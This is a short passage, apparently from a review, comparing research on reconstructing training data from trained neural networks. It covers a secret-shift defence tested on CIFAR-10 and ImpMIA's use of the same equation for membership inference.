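An attacker needs some prior knowledge to reconstruct training data, such as the range of possible pixel values. Haim and colleagues used this range in their search, and any attacker would know it for ordinary images. Refael and colleagues suggest hiding the range by shifting all the training data by a secret amount. When they shifted CIFAR-10 images by 0.5, the reconstructions kept only vague features of a few training images, and with a shift of 5 the attack failed completely. They acknowledge that an attacker might work out the shift from the model.

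Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved the reconstructions, while Refael and colleagues argue that it makes a network harder to attack, because more alternative datasets fit a network that is closer to the theoretical solution. Both can be true if prior knowledge rules out most of the alternatives.

According to *ImpMIA* (2025), reconstruction attacks of this kind have worked only on simple models trained on up to a few thousand examples. *ImpMIA* uses the same equation for membership inference instead. The attacker starts with a pool of real records and checks which ones best account for the model's weights, rather than searching through every possible image.
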